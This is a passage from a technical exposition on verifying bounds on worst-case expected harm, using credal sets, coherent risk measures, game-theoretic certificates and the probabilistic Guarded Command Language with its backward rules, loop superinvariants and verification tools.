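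A verifier can often check regularity on the functional itself. Suppose the outcomes are real numbers x and U(min(x², N)) ≤ B for every N. Let f_n decrease to 0, with f_1 ≤ M. On the interval from −R to R, Dini's theorem gives f_n ≤ ε for all large n, so everywhere

f_n ≤ ε + M × min(x², R²)/R²,

and therefore U(f_n) ≤ ε + M·B/R². Since ε can be as small and R as large as desired, U is regular. One bound on the second moment is enough.

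Delbaen (2022), in *Monetary Utility Functions on C_b(X) Spaces*, shows that a weaker condition is enough to rule out finitely additive probabilities that are not countably additive. It requires that U(f_n) rise to U(f) whenever bounded continuous functions f_n increase to a bounded continuous f. The matching set of probabilities is weakly closed but may not be compact. For example, let U(f) be the least upper bound of f on the real line, which is the worst case over all distributions. This U meets Delbaen's condition but is not regular, because the ramps min(1, max(0, x − n)) decrease to 0 and each has upper expectation 1. The proof is difficult because some of the linear functionals that represent U put probability on "points at infinity" outside the space. Delbaen shows that the functionals that put none there are dense in the full set, so dropping the rest leaves U unchanged.

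If U must also give a finite value to every unbounded continuous function, the axioms alone suffice. Delbaen proves that a single compact set of outcomes then has probability 1 under every distribution in the family. The finiteness requirement excludes even a family containing only the standard normal distribution, under which exp(x²) has an infinite expected value.

### Functions under a reference distribution

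In finance and statistics there is often a reference distribution P that settles which events are impossible. U then acts on essentially bounded functions, those that are bounded outside an event of P-probability 0, and ignores changes on such events. The extra condition is the Fatou property: if functions f_n share one bound and converge to f with P-probability 1, then

U(f) ≤ lower limit of U(f_n).

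*Coherent Risk Measures on General Probability Spaces* (Delbaen, 2002) proves that a functional that obeys the four axioms has the Fatou property if and only if it is the least upper bound of expected values over a set of countably additive distributions that have densities with respect to P. The Fatou property makes the cone of acceptable gambles closed in a topology where separation produces densities, and the rest of the argument is as before.

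The set may contain no distribution that attains the worst case. Let P be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and let U(f) be the essential supremum of f, the smallest number that f exceeds with probability 0. For f(x) = x this is 1, but every distribution with a density gives x a mean below 1. For conditional value-at-risk, densities are at most 1/r, so the set is weakly compact and, for each f, some member attains the worst case.

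The choice of function space matters even more when losses can be unbounded. According to *The strong Fatou property of risk measures* (2018), the Fatou property still suffices on the spaces L^p, whose members have a finite p-th moment. It no longer guarantees a tractable representation on general Orlicz spaces, where another growth function replaces the p-th power, so a stronger version of the property is needed.

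### What closure does to a harm bound

Theorems of this kind give closed sets, but evidence may describe a set that is not closed. Suppose the outcome is the distance in metres between a robot arm and a person, and all we know is that it is always one of 1, 1/2, 1/3, …. Let C be the convex hull of the point masses at these distances, where a point mass is the distribution that makes one outcome certain. Every member of C gives probability 0 to contact (distance 0). But f(1/n) tends to f(0) for every continuous f, so the point masses converge weakly to the point mass at 0. The weak closure of C therefore contains a distribution that gives contact probability 1.

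A harm function that equals 1 on contact and 0 otherwise therefore has worst-case expected value 0 over C and 1 over the closure. The functional on bounded continuous functions is the same for both sets. No continuous certificate can prove the bound of 0 for C, because if f is continuous and f(0) ≥ 1, then f(1/n) converges to a limit of at least 1.

The bound on expected harm over C also holds over the closure of C when the harm function h is lower semicontinuous and bounded below. Lower semicontinuous means that harm at a point is never above the lower limit of harm at nearby points. The indicator of an open set is an example. Any such h is the limit of an increasing sequence of bounded continuous functions h_k, so by monotone convergence E_p(h) is the least upper bound of E_p(h_k) over k, for every p. Each h_k has the same worst-case expected value over C as over the closure, because E_p(h_k)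 is weakly continuous in p. Taking the least upper bound over k gives the same equality for h.

If a harm h is upper semicontinuous, such as the indicator of a closed set, taking the closure of the set of distributions can raise its upper bound, as it does for contact. If the closure is compact, the functional U still determines the exact worst case of h over the closure, because Denis and colleagues prove that U(f_k) falls to U(h) when bounded continuous f_k decrease to h. A certified bound on a continuous f ≥ h is therefore safe for the original set but may be pessimistic.

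So it matters whether a specification counts a boundary case as harmful. "The arm comes closer than one centimetre" describes an open set, so taking the closure of the set of distributions does not change its bound, but "the arm comes to one centimetre or closer" describes a closed set, and its bound may rise. An engineer would often want the higher bound, because no sensor can distinguish contact from a sufficiently small gap.

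### Unbounded harm

When a harm function is continuous but unbounded, the worst-case expected harm over a weakly compact set of distributions may not be attained. Denis and colleagues give an example on the outcomes 1, 2, 3, …, where outcome n causes harm n. P_1 makes outcome 1 certain, and for n ≥ 2, P_n gives outcome n probability 1/n and outcome 1 the rest. These distributions form a weakly compact set and converge weakly to P_1, whose expected harm is 1. But the expected harm under P_n is 2 − 1/n, so the worst case is 2 and no distribution in the set attains it.

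A verifier also cannot ignore extreme harm. In the example, the part of harm above any threshold k has upper expectation 1, because the rare outcome n contributes n × 1/n = 1 to expected harm however large n is. A verifier can truncate harm at a high threshold with little error if some faster-growing function of harm also has a finite upper expectation. For instance, if U(h²) ≤ B, then the part of h above k has upper expectation at most B/k, but in the example U(h²) is infinite.

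### Sets without a common reference distribution

Some credal sets have no reference distribution. One example is the set of point masses at all x between 0 and 1. A reference distribution would have to give positive probability to each of these uncountably many points, but a distribution can do that for at most countably many. The best-known example in probability theory is Peng's G-expectation, which models a diffusion with uncertain volatility.

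The problem partly disappears for continuous harm functions. The point masses at rational x give a continuous function the same upper expectation as all the point masses, and a single distribution with positive probability at every rational serves as a reference for them. Bion-Nadal and Kervarec (2010), in *Risk Measuring under Model Uncertainty*, prove that every regular functional on bounded continuous functions has a representation of this kind, with countably many distributions that all have densities with respect to one P. For discontinuous harm functions, the smaller set can give a different upper expectation. If harm is 1 at one irrational x and 0 elsewhere, its upper expectation is 0 over the rational point masses and 1 over all of them.

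The obstacle returns when U acts on all bounded measurable functions. *Model Spaces for Risk Measures* (2017) observes that continuity from above on that larger space implies that a reference distribution exists. The point masses have no reference distribution, and continuity from above fails for them because the indicators of the open intervals from 0 to 1/n decrease to 0 while each has upper expectation 1.

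Without a reference distribution, analysts replace "with probability 1" with "quasi-surely", which means except on a polar event, one that has probability 0 under every member of the set. Cohen (2011), in *Quasi-sure analysis, aggregation and dual representations of sublinear expectations in general spaces*, explains why conditioning is then hard. Each distribution determines a conditional expectation only up to an event of probability 0. Countably many of these events can be discarded together, but uncountably many may cover the whole space. Cohen avoids this by assuming that the set has a dominating family of distributions concentrated on disjoint parts of the space, so that conditional expectations can be defined on each part and joined. The point masses on a square satisfy this assumption, but it fails if we add the uniform distribution on the square.

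Taking a worst case can also destroy measurability, the property that lets a function have an expected value. Suppose an adversary sees a number y₁ between 0 and 1 and then picks y₂, and harm is 1 when the pair falls in a set B and 0 otherwise. The worst-case harm given y₁ is 1 exactly when some y₂ puts the pair in B, so it is the indicator of the projection of B onto the first axis. Borel sets are those built from open sets by countable set operations, and Mikhail Suslin found Borel sets B whose projections are not Borel. A standard repair is to replace Borel functions with the slightly larger class of upper semianalytic functions, whose upper level sets are continuous images of Polish spaces. Taking worst cases of these functions over well-behaved sets of distributions gives functions in the same class.

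### Certificates as bets

Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk's game-theoretic probability starts from certificates instead of distributions. One player, Gambler, chooses a bet Z from those on offer, and another, World, chooses the outcome. The upper expectation of h is the smallest starting capital c₀ for which some bet guarantees c₀ + Z ≥ h at every outcome, or the greatest lower bound of such capitals if there is no smallest.

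*Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (Frongillo, 2025) illustrates this with the problem of dividing the stakes in an unfinished contest. Alexa wins 100 dollars if she wins two more even matches. A gambler with 25 dollars can bet it all on her first match and, if she wins, bet the resulting 50 dollars on the second, ending with exactly 100 dollars or nothing. Pascal used this method. Fermat counted four equally likely outcomes of the two matches, one of which wins the prize, and also got 25 dollars.

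The two methods agree when the order of play does not matter. If Gambler moves first, World can respond with the worst outcome, and the value of the game is the best certified bound. If World moves first, it commits to a distribution. When every bet can be scaled up, World does best to choose a distribution under which no bet has a positive expected gain, so the value is the worst expected harm over the credal set of such distributions. The first value is never below the second, and the two are equal when minimax duality holds. A certified bound therefore holds for every distribution in the credal set, but a bound that holds for all of them may have no certificate if duality fails.

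The correspondence can fail on an infinite space if only ordinary, countably additive distributions are allowed. Let y, between 0 and 1, be the fraction of a tank that leaks, and suppose that Gambler may buy or sell any multiple of y at price 0. The only ordinary distribution consistent with these prices makes y = 0 certain. Let harm be 1 if there is any leak and 0 otherwise. Its worst-case expected value is then 0, but a certificate c₀ + βy ≥ 1 for every y > 0 needs c₀ ≥ 1, because βy approaches 0 as y does. The two values differ because the certificate must also cover finitely additive probabilities, including one that gives probability 1 to (0, a] for every a > 0. Under that probability, y has expected value 0, as the prices require, but harm has expected value 1.

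In Frongillo's analysis, the usual minimax theorem does not apply here because it needs a compact set of distributions on which expected harm is upper semicontinuous. In the weak topology, the set of distributions on the interval is compact, but the leak indicator is not upper semicontinuous. Under total variation, a stricter notion of distance, expected harm is continuous but the set is not compact. So lower semicontinuity, which ensures that replacing a set of distributions with its closure leaves the bound unchanged, is not enough to make certificates exact. A harm function that counts only leaks of at least a fraction a is upper semicontinuous, and y/a certifies its bound of 0.

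Shafer and Vovk use five axioms. The first four match the rules for upper expectations. In a draft he marks as work in progress, Frongillo shows that these four characterise worst-case expectations over sets of finitely additive probabilities. Duality always holds for such probabilities when bets can be combined and scaled freely and no bet guarantees a profit. The fifth axiom requires U(f_n) to rise to U(f) whenever non-negative f_n increase to f. It resembles countable additivity, and every worst-case expectation over ordinary distributions satisfies it. The leak example violates it, because the event of a leak of at least 1/n has upper expectation 0 for every n, but the event of a leak of any size has upper expectation 1.

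Even with the fifth axiom, there may be no ordinary distribution that lies below the functional. Frongillo cites a counterexample of Delbaen's on the interval from 0 to 1. One functional with this property assigns to f the smallest c for which the event f > c is meagre. A meagre set is a countable union of sets whose closures contain no interval. Countable unions of meagre sets are meagre, so all five axioms hold. But every ordinary distribution p on the interval gives probability 1 to some meagre set. We can choose a countable dense set D of points that each have probability 0 under p, and for each k cover D by an open set G_k with p(G_k) < 1/k. The complement of each G_k is closed and contains no interval, and the union of these complements has probability 1. The functional gives that union the value 0, so p cannot lie below it.

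On continuous functions the same functional is the maximum, which is the upper expectation of all distributions on the interval. Delbaen's 2022 theorem and his counterexample are therefore compatible, because continuity along increasing sequences is enough for bounded continuous functions but not for all bounded measurable ones. Cohen quotes a representation theorem under which it would be enough for all bounded measurable functions, but the counterexample shows that this theorem needs a further assumption. Miranda (2025), in *Imprecise probabilities and belief functions*, still lists it as a drawback of credal sets that convex sets of countably additive probabilities have no satisfactory characterisation.

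One of Frongillo's positive results may matter more for checking harm bounds than a general characterisation. If the evidence consists of finitely many limits on expected values, and every outcome has positive probability under some permitted distribution, then the best certified bound equals the worst case over ordinary distributions for every bounded measurable harm function. This requires no topological assumption on the space. The proof uses a theorem about e-variables by Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf.

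The leak example fails the second requirement because no permitted distribution allows a leak. It would meet the requirement if the evidence were instead that the mean of y is at most 0.001. The certified bound on the probability of any leak would still be 1, but it would now be exact, because one permitted distribution has the tank always leaking one thousandth of its contents. For leaks of at least a tenth of the tank, the certificate 10y gives a bound of 0.01.

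## How is worst-case harm computed backwards through a program?

A program that makes some choices at random and leaves others to an adversary determines a credal set, the set of distributions over final states that the adversary can bring about. This set is usually far too large to handle. If the adversary makes one yes-or-no decision in each round of a loop, there are 1,048,576 fixed plans for the first twenty rounds, and the adversary may also pick a plan at random. Program verifiers therefore compute the upper expectation of harm without constructing the set. They start with the harm of each final state and work back through the program one statement at a time.

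### From Dijkstra to pGCL

In the mid-1970s Edsger Dijkstra showed how to reason backwards about programs without randomness. A program's weakest precondition for a given goal is the set of initial states from which the program is certain to finish and reach that goal. Dijkstra's Guarded Command Language also includes demonic choice, where the program may do either of two things and a proof must cover both. McIver and Morgan explain in *Abstraction, Refinement and Proof for Probabilistic Systems* that this lets a program serve as a specification. "Set r to a square root of s" becomes a demonic choice between r := √s and r := −√s, and an implementation that always sets r to the positive root meets the specification.

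In the early 1980s Dexter Kozen replaced true-or-false goals with real-valued functions of the state, so that working backwards through a program gives expected values. Kozen's language had probabilistic choice instead of demonic choice, so its programs could no longer leave a choice unspecified. He Jifeng, Karen Seidel and Annabelle McIver restored demonic choice by modelling a program as a function from initial states to sets of distributions, and Carroll Morgan, McIver and Seidel supplied the matching backward rules in 1996. The resulting language, with both kinds of choice, is the probabilistic Guarded Command Language (pGCL).

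In pGCL a nearly fair coin is a demonic choice between a coin that lands heads with probability 0.49 and one with probability 0.51. Its credal set contains every bias from 0.49 to 0.51, because the adversary can choose between the two coins at random. McIver and Morgan point out that nobody could implement a specification that required a probability of exactly 0.5, since no physical coin is perfectly fair.

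### The rules

Let h be a nonnegative harm function on final states. For a program A, awp[A](h) maps each initial state to the largest expected value of h that the adversary can achieve by running A from that state. For a benefit f, wp[A](f) gives the smallest expected value instead. Kaminski (2019), in *Advanced Weakest Precondition Calculi for Probabilistic Programs*, abbreviates "weakest pre-expectation" as wp and its "angelic" version as awp. The word "angelic" fits a friendly chooser who maximises a benefit, but here the maximiser is the adversary because h measures harm.

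| Program | Meaning | Worst-case harm before it runs |
|---|---|---|
| skip | do nothing | h |
| x := e | give x the value of e | h with e in place of x |
| A; B | run A, then B | awp[A](awp[B](h)) |
| if φ then A else B | test φ | awp[A](h) where φ holds, awp[B](h) elsewhere |
| A [p] B | run A with probability p, otherwise B | p·awp[A](h) + (1 − p)·awp[B](h) |
| A □ B | the adversary picks A or B | the larger of awp[A](h) and awp[B](h) |
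| while φ do A | repeat A as long as φ holds | the least X that equals awp[A](X) where φ holds and h elsewhere |

The rules for wp are the same except that demonic choice takes the smaller value, because wp gives a lower bound on benefit rather than an upper bound on harm. McIver and Morgan describe a factory-made device that sets x to −y with a probability between 1/3 and 3/4, and to y otherwise. In pGCL this is a demonic choice between the two extreme devices. If y is positive, x is positive with probability 2/3 under one extreme and 1/4 under the other. The guaranteed probability is therefore 1/4 if a positive x is the goal, and the upper bound is 2/3 if a positive x is the harm.

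Under the rule for sequences, worst-case harm also depends on what the adversary knows at each choice. Suppose a program flips a fair coin, an adversary names a face, and harm is 1 if the name is right. If the coin is flipped first, the last step is the adversary's choice, which can always match the coin, so the worst-case harm is 1. If the adversary names a face first, the last step is the coin flip, which matches either name with probability 1/2, so the maximum over the two names is also 1/2. The rules assume the adversary sees every variable set so far, so if the coin is flipped first but kept secret until the end, the bound of 1 is valid but too high.

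Kaminski proves that awp[A](h) equals the largest expected value of h over all ways of resolving the adversary's choices, so the rules give the worst case over the credal set. From each initial state, awp[A] is monotone, subadditive and positively homogeneous, like any upper expectation. It need not keep constants unchanged, because a run that never finishes has no final state and contributes 0, so awp[A](1), the largest probability of finishing, may be below 1. The rules pass random variables backwards, not just events, because worst-case probabilities of events do not determine worst-case expectations.

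### Loops as least fixed points

For a loop "while φ do A", let Φ(X) be the function that equals h where φ fails and awp[A](X) where φ holds. Φ(0) counts only the harm of runs that stop before the first round. Applying Φ again adds the runs that stop after one round, and Φⁿ(0) covers all runs with fewer than n rounds. These functions increase with n, and their limit is the worst-case harm of the loop. Kaminski proves that every pGCL program has the continuity property that Kleene's fixed-point theorem requires, so the limit is the least solution of X = Φ(X).

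Taking the least solution means that running forever counts as harmless. If a system that hangs is itself dangerous, the verifier needs the "liberal" version of the calculus, which adds the probability of never finishing and takes the greatest solution instead. The two versions are conjugate in much the same way as upper and lower expectations. If wlp[A](f) is the smallest value, over all adversaries, of the expected value of f plus the probability of never finishing, and h lies between 0 and 1, then

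awp[A](h) = 1 − wlp[A](1 − h).

So an upper bound on the probability of harm is equivalent to a lower bound on the probability that the program finishes safely or never finishes.

### The induction rule for upper bounds

Suppose a non-negative function I of the state satisfies I ≥ h where φ fails and I ≥ awp[A](I) where φ holds. Then the worst-case harm of the loop is at most I in every state.

The two conditions together mean that Φ(I) ≤ I. If Φⁿ(0) ≤ I for some n, then Φⁿ⁺¹(0) ≤ Φ(I) ≤ I because Φ is monotone. Since 0 ≤ I, it follows by induction that Φⁿ(0) ≤ I for every n, and therefore the limit is also at most I. The general form of this argument, for any monotone map on a complete lattice, is Park's Lemma.

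A function I that satisfies Φ(I) ≤ I is a superinvariant, and it serves as a certificate like those in linear programming. The verifier pushes I backwards through the loop body once and compares the result with I, without reasoning about how many times the loop runs.

### A loop with an adversary

In each round of the following loop, the system stops safely with probability 0.9. Otherwise, an adversary either retries or takes an action that leads to harm or a retry, each with probability 1/2.

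```
m := running;
while m = running do
    { m := safe } [0.9]
    { { m := running } □ { { m := harmed } [1/2] { m := running } } }
```

The harm function is 1 if m = harmed and 0 if m = safe. Let x be the worst-case probability of harm while the loop is running. A retry leads back to x, and the dangerous action gives 1/2 + x/2, so

x = 0.1 × max(x, 1/2 + x/2).

Since x is a probability, it is never more than 1/2 + x/2, so the adversary does best to take the action every time. Then x = 0.05 + 0.05x, which gives x = 1/19, or about 0.0526. Starting from 0, repeated application of Φ gives 0.05, 0.0525 and 0.052625, approaching 1/19 from below.

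We can verify a bound of 0.06 without the equation. Let I be 1 if m = harmed, 0 if m = safe and 0.06 if m = running. Working backwards through the body, the dangerous action gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.53, and a retry gives 0.06. We take the larger value, 0.53, and the probabilistic choice then gives 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.53 = 0.053. Since 0.053 is at most 0.06, the induction rule proves the bound for every strategy of the adversary, including those that depend on the whole history. Kaminski shows that the result of a successful check is itself a valid bound, so 0.053 also holds, and another pass lowers it to 0.05265.

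The same calculation can handle uncertainty about the probabilities. Suppose the engineer knows only that the chance of a safe stop in each round is between 0.88 and 0.92, and lets the adversary choose the value within that range. The guess of 0.06 now fails the check, because 0.12 × 0.53 = 0.0636 is more than 0.06. A guess of 0.07 passes, because 0.12 × 0.535 = 0.0642 is less than 0.07.

The wp rules give the guaranteed probability y of a safe stop in the original loop. Since y = 0.9 + 0.1 × min(y, y/2), y = 18/19. The two results add up to 1 because the loop ends with probability 1 whatever the adversary does.

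A superinvariant can also be a formula that covers infinitely many cases. In *The Generalised Substitution Language extended to probabilistic programs*, Morgan considers a machine that adds up a list of n numbers. After each addition, it moves to the next number with probability c, and otherwise adds the same number again. The harm is a wrong total. Let I be 1 if the total is already wrong, and 1 − cʳ if the total is right so far and r numbers remain. One round from a correct total gives at most c × (1 − cʳ⁻¹) + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − cʳ, so the machine returns a wrong total with probability at most 1 − cⁿ. For c = 0.999 and a hundred numbers, the bound is about 0.095. The exact probability depends on the list, and is 0 if every number is 0. Morgan proves the matching guarantee that the total is correct with probability at least cⁿ, and remarks that the method would not be practical if it had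 to produce exact values.

In the adversary's loop, a constant guess for the running state passes the check exactly when it is a true bound. Some other loops have true bounds that fail the check. *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (Basgöze, Batz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that flips a fair coin until it lands heads and adds 1 to its cost for each tails. The expected cost is 1, but the guess "at most 1 in every state" fails because it also assigns a cost of 1 to the finished program. The check gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 1.5, which is above the guess of 1. A stronger rule, k-induction, first replaces the guess with the smaller of the guess and the result of the check, which lowers the value for the finished program to 0. The next check gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 1 and succeeds.

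### Why lower bounds need more

Kaminski shows that the mirror-image rule for lower bounds is unsound, since I ≤ Φ(I) does not guarantee that I is a lower bound. Suppose the loop above has no automatic safe stop, and in each round the adversary either retries or ends the loop, safely with probability 1/2 and with harm otherwise. For the guaranteed probability of a safe ending, Φ(y) = min(y, 1/2). The guess y = 1/2 satisfies y ≤ Φ(y), but the adversary can retry forever, so the true guarantee is 0. Every number from 0 to 1/2 solves y = Φ(y), and the true guarantee is the least solution. The rule for upper bounds still holds because the least solution lies below all the others, but a function that satisfies I ≤ Φ(I) may lie above the least solution.

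Extra conditions can rule out such solutions. Morgan's rule requires that I nowhere exceed the probability of termination. Kaminski gives a relaxed form, due to McIver and Morgan, which requires that I be bounded and that some positive multiple of it stay below the probability of termination. The mirror-image rule is sound if the loop ends with probability 1 under every adversary and I is at most 1. In the loop with worst-case harm 1/19, the guess 0.05 gives 0.1 × 0.525 = 0.0525, which is larger than 0.05, so 0.05 is a lower bound on the worst-case harm.

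For unbounded functions, a loop can terminate with probability 1 and its equation can still have more than one solution. In Kaminski's counterexample, a loop flips a fair coin each round and either stops or adds 1 to x, while a separate variable k counts the rounds. From inside the loop, the expected final value of x is x + 1. But x + 1 + 2ᵏ⁺¹ solves the same equation, even though the loop lasts only two rounds on average. The extra term doubles each round while the chance of still being in the loop halves, so its expected value stays constant, although it is never part of the final value of x.

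Because the worst case is a maximum over the adversary's strategies, a verifier can also bound worst-case harm from below by fixing one strategy and finding a lower bound on the harm of the resulting program. In the example, if the adversary always takes the dangerous action, the rounds are independent copies of each other. Kaminski's formula for such loops then divides the probability of harm in a round by the probability of leaving the loop, which gives 0.05/0.95 = 1/19. *Programmatic Strategy Synthesis* (2023) derives a general proof rule for lower bounds on the maximal expected values of loops with nondeterministic choices.

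In computability theory, the order of difficulty appears to be reversed. Kaminski proves that a computer can list all lower bounds on a program's expected value, essentially by running the loop for more and more rounds, but cannot list all upper bounds. So no algorithm can find a superinvariant for every true upper bound, even though a proposed one is often easy to check. Kaminski calls this seemingly paradoxical and knows of no good explanation.

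### What the tools can handle

Current tools differ mainly in how much of the proof the user must write. The most manual is the library in *pGCL for Isabelle* (Cock, 2025), which is built for Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks each step of a proof against a small set of logical rules. The library defines demonic choice as a minimum, so its statements are guarantees. For example, if an opponent may choose between a coin with a 2/3 chance of heads and one with a 2/3 chance of tails, the chance of heads is at least 1/3. The larger tutorial example is the Monty Hall game, where a host hides a prize behind one of three doors and opens another door after the contestant's guess. Isabelle can calculate the contestant's chances, 1/3 for staying and 2/3 for switching, by unfolding the whole program, but Cock warns that the formulas generally grow exponentially with the program's length. If the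 user instead annotates each step of the game, the work grows only linearly.

Schröer, Batz and colleagues (2026), in *Caesar*, describe an open-source verifier that automates the checking. The user writes a program, the bound and a superinvariant for each loop, and marks the procedure with the keyword "coproc" to request an upper bound. Caesar works backwards through the program and passes the resulting inequality to Z3, a solver for logical and arithmetical formulas. One example is a protocol that sends a file over a channel that loses each packet with probability 0.01 and gives up on a packet after a fixed number of tries. Caesar checks that the transmission fails with probability at most

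1 − (1 − 0.01^tries)^packets.

With two tries and a hundred packets, this is about 0.00995. The proof covers all values of both parameters, which a search through a finite list of states could not do.

Caesar also has rules for lower bounds. One, from *Aiming Low Is Harder* (2019), uses the optional stopping theorem, a result about the expected fortune of a gambler who stops at a random time. Caesar warns users who apply a rule to a bound of the wrong direction. When a proof fails, running the loop for a fixed number of rounds can refute the bound. Caesar also allows adversarial and friendly choices in the same program, as in a two-player game.

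Schröer and colleagues report that verification is almost instant on most of their test cases, but they give no new measurements because the field has no stable benchmark. They expect difficulties with larger projects, particularly in machine learning, which relies heavily on sampling from continuous distributions. Finding superinvariants is still largely the user's job, and they plan to try using language models for this. Since Caesar checks every proposal, a bad one wastes time but does not compromise the proof.

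The main obstacle to handling larger programs is the size of the formulas. Basgöze and colleagues give the example of a program that goes through an array of N entries and, for each positive entry, flips a coin that may reset x to 0. A case-by-case formula for the expected final value of x has 2ᴺ cases, one for each pattern of positive and non-positive numbers. But only the number of positive entries matters, so a decision diagram, which merges branches that lead to the same result, grows quadratically. Their tool, DDSolve, also uses a solver to remove branches that no state can reach. For one program, this reduced a diagram from 1,923,612 nodes to 1,723.

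DDSolve verifies a network protocol with 25 participants and array programs with hundreds of entries, where the previous limit for both was 5. Demonic choice did not notably change its lead over Caesar. Caesar was faster on some tasks, such as one array program whose diagram DDSolve could not prune. DDSolve can handle nested loops by unrolling them together until the result stops changing, but for proofs by induction users have to rewrite nested loops by hand as a single loop. The programs tested are small compared with ordinary software, and the gains apply to discrete distributions.

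Some adversaries choose from infinitely many options, such as the real numbers. *Quantifier Elimination and Craig Interpolation, Quantitatively* (2025) shows how to compute an explicit formula for the largest or smallest expected outcome of a loop-free program with such choices, if its arithmetic is linear. A verifier can use the formula to check a candidate bound for a loop.

*A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (Zilberstein, Kozen and colleagues, 2025) presents a logic that specifies the distribution of outcomes rather than a single expected value. One of its three case studies simulates a fair coin with a coin whose bias an adversary keeps changing. The proof establishes in one specification that the simulation ends and that both results have probability 1/2. Another proof covers a randomised solver for logical formulas when an adversary controls some of its heuristics.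 The rules for combining programs depend on convex sets. Earlier work had shown that arbitrary sets of distributions admit no well-behaved sequential composition, and allowing the adversary to randomise solves this problem by making the sets convex. The extra detail is unnecessary for a single harm bound, but it helps when a specification concerns several outcomes.

*Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (2026) extends the backward calculation to several expected values at once and gives rules for upper and lower bounds on loops. The strategy that maximises one quantity may not maximise another, so there may be no single strategy that achieves all the worst cases computed separately. A language model helped write formal proofs of all the paper's theorems in Lean, another proof assistant, and the process uncovered subtle edge cases.

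Users of any of these tools must also trust that the backward rules match what programs do. In May 2026 Schröer and colleagues noted that two existing formalisations, one in Lean and one in the proof assistant Rocq, covered neither nondeterministic choice nor unbounded loops. *Countable Nondeterminism in Weighted Programming* (October 2026) gives a Lean proof that relates the rules to a step-by-step model of how programs run. The proof applies to programs with unbounded loops, user-defined rewards and choices among countably many options, and it is the first computer-checked result of this kind to cover all three features.

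## Which expectation transformers come from real programs?

The backward rules turn a program into an expectation transformer, which maps each random variable on final states to its guaranteed expected value from each initial state. Many maps of the same type correspond to no program. A verifier who gets a transformer from an analysis tool, or who reasons about transformers algebraically without the program text, needs a way to test whether a transformer could come from a program. Computer scientists call such a test a healthiness condition. They usually state it for wp, the guaranteed value of a benefit, and conjugacy extends the results to worst-case harm.

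### Two programs with the same event probabilities

Morgan, McIver and Sanders (1999), in *Probably Hoare?*, compare two programs that set x to A, B or C:

```
fair:    { x := A } □ { { x := B } [1/2] { x := C } }
unfair:  { { x := A } □ { x := B } } [1/2] { { x := A } □ { x := C } }
```

In "fair", the adversary picks either A or a coin flip between B and C. In "unfair", the coin lands first, and the adversary then picks from A and B or from A and C, depending on the result. With three outcomes there are eight events, and the guaranteed probability of each is the same for both programs:

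| Event | fair | unfair |
|---|---|---|
| none of the outcomes | 0 | 0 |
| x = A | min(1, 0) = 0 | ½·min(1, 0) + ½·min(1, 0) = 0 |
| x = B | min(0, ½) = 0 | ½·min(0, 1) + ½·min(0, 0) = 0 |
| x = C | min(0, ½) = 0 | ½·min(0, 0) + ½·min(0, 1) = 0 |
| x ≠ A | min(0, 1) = 0 | ½·min(0, 1) + ½·min(0, 1) = 0 |
| x ≠ B | min(1, ½) = ½ | ½·min(1, 0) + ½·min(1, 1) = ½ |
| x ≠ C | min(1, ½) = ½ | ½·min(1, 1) + ½·min(1, 0) = ½ |
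| any outcome | 1 | 1 |

The upper probabilities agree too, since each is 1 minus the lower probability of the opposite event.

Now let f = [x = A] + 2[x = B], where square brackets denote the indicator of an event, so f is 1 at A, 2 at B and 0 at C. In "fair", both of the adversary's options give f an expected value of 1, so the guaranteed value is 1. In "unfair", the guaranteed value is ½·min(1, 2) + ½·min(1, 0) = ½. If f measures harm instead of benefit, the worst-case expected value is 1 in "fair" and 3/2 in "unfair".

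The reason is that "unfair" and "fair" have different credal sets. Let b and c be the probabilities of B and C. In "unfair", the adversary can reach every pair with b and c between 0 and ½, which is a square. In "fair", the coin keeps b equal to c, so the set is only the diagonal of that square. The expected value of f is 1 + b − c, which is constant on the diagonal but varies on the rest of the square. The limits on events amount to b ≤ ½ and c ≤ ½, so they describe the square in both cases.

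This difference matters even to a verifier who cares only about the probability of one harmful event, because another program may run afterwards. Suppose that program causes harm with probability ½ if x = A, always if x = B, and never if x = C. The probability of harm is then half the expected value of f. That probability is exactly ½ after "fair", but after "unfair" the adversary can make it anything from ¼ to ¾. The table is therefore not enough to calculate the probability of harm for the combined program. Morgan and colleagues call a description compositional if the description of a whole follows from those of its parts. They give the example of chemistry, where weight is useful in describing reactions because, unlike colour, it is compositional.

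Random variables restore compositionality. Working backwards through the second program turns the indicator of harm into f/2, which is not the indicator of any event, and we then work backwards through the first program from f/2. Morgan and colleagues believe that Kozen, who first used random variables in this way, did not realise that demonic choice makes them necessary, not just convenient.

### Programs as sets of subdistributions

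To identify which transformers come from real programs, we need a model of programs that doesn't rely on transformers. *Probabilistic models for the guarded command language* (He, Seidel and McIver, 1997) provides the relational model, which assigns to each initial state a set of distributions over the final states and one extra state that represents never finishing. We can drop the extra state and use subdistributions, whose probabilities may add up to less than 1. The shortfall is the probability that the program never finishes.

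For a sequence of two programs, the adversary picks a distribution from the first program's set and then, for every intermediate state, a distribution from the second program's set for that state. The result is the average of the second program's distributions, weighted by the probabilities of the intermediate states. The transformer of the sequence is much simpler, since it is just the two programs' transformers applied one after the other.

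The model requires the sets to be convex because an implementer may settle a demonic choice by flipping a coin of any bias. Convexity also makes it easy to specify a probability of at least p. Morgan and colleagues give the example of a primality test that detects a composite number with probability at least ½. The specification is a demonic choice between detecting it with probability 1 and detecting it with probability exactly ½, and mixing the two gives every probability in between. Twenty rounds of the test miss a composite number with probability at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

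The sets must also be upward closed, meaning that if a set contains a subdistribution, it also contains every subdistribution that gives each final state at least as much probability. This allows an implementation to finish more often than its specification requires. "P correctly implements Q" then means that P's set lies inside Q's for every initial state. By this test "fair" correctly implements "unfair", but not the other way round.

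Upward closure treats a program that may hang as one that may do anything. Suppose a program finishes safely with probability 0.9 and hangs otherwise. Its upward-closed set also contains the distribution with probability 0.9 of safety and 0.1 of harm. Guaranteed benefits don't change, because a non-negative benefit has its smallest expected value at the lowest members of the set. But the largest expected harm over the set rises from 0 to 0.1. In this model, a verifier should therefore bound a harm h between 0 and 1 through the benefit 1 − h. If the guaranteed expected value of that benefit is at least 1 − c, then the expected harm plus the probability of never finishing is at most c.

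To match sets with transformers one to one, we must also require the sets to be closed, because on a finite state space a set and its closure have the same transformer.

### McIver–Morgan sublinearity

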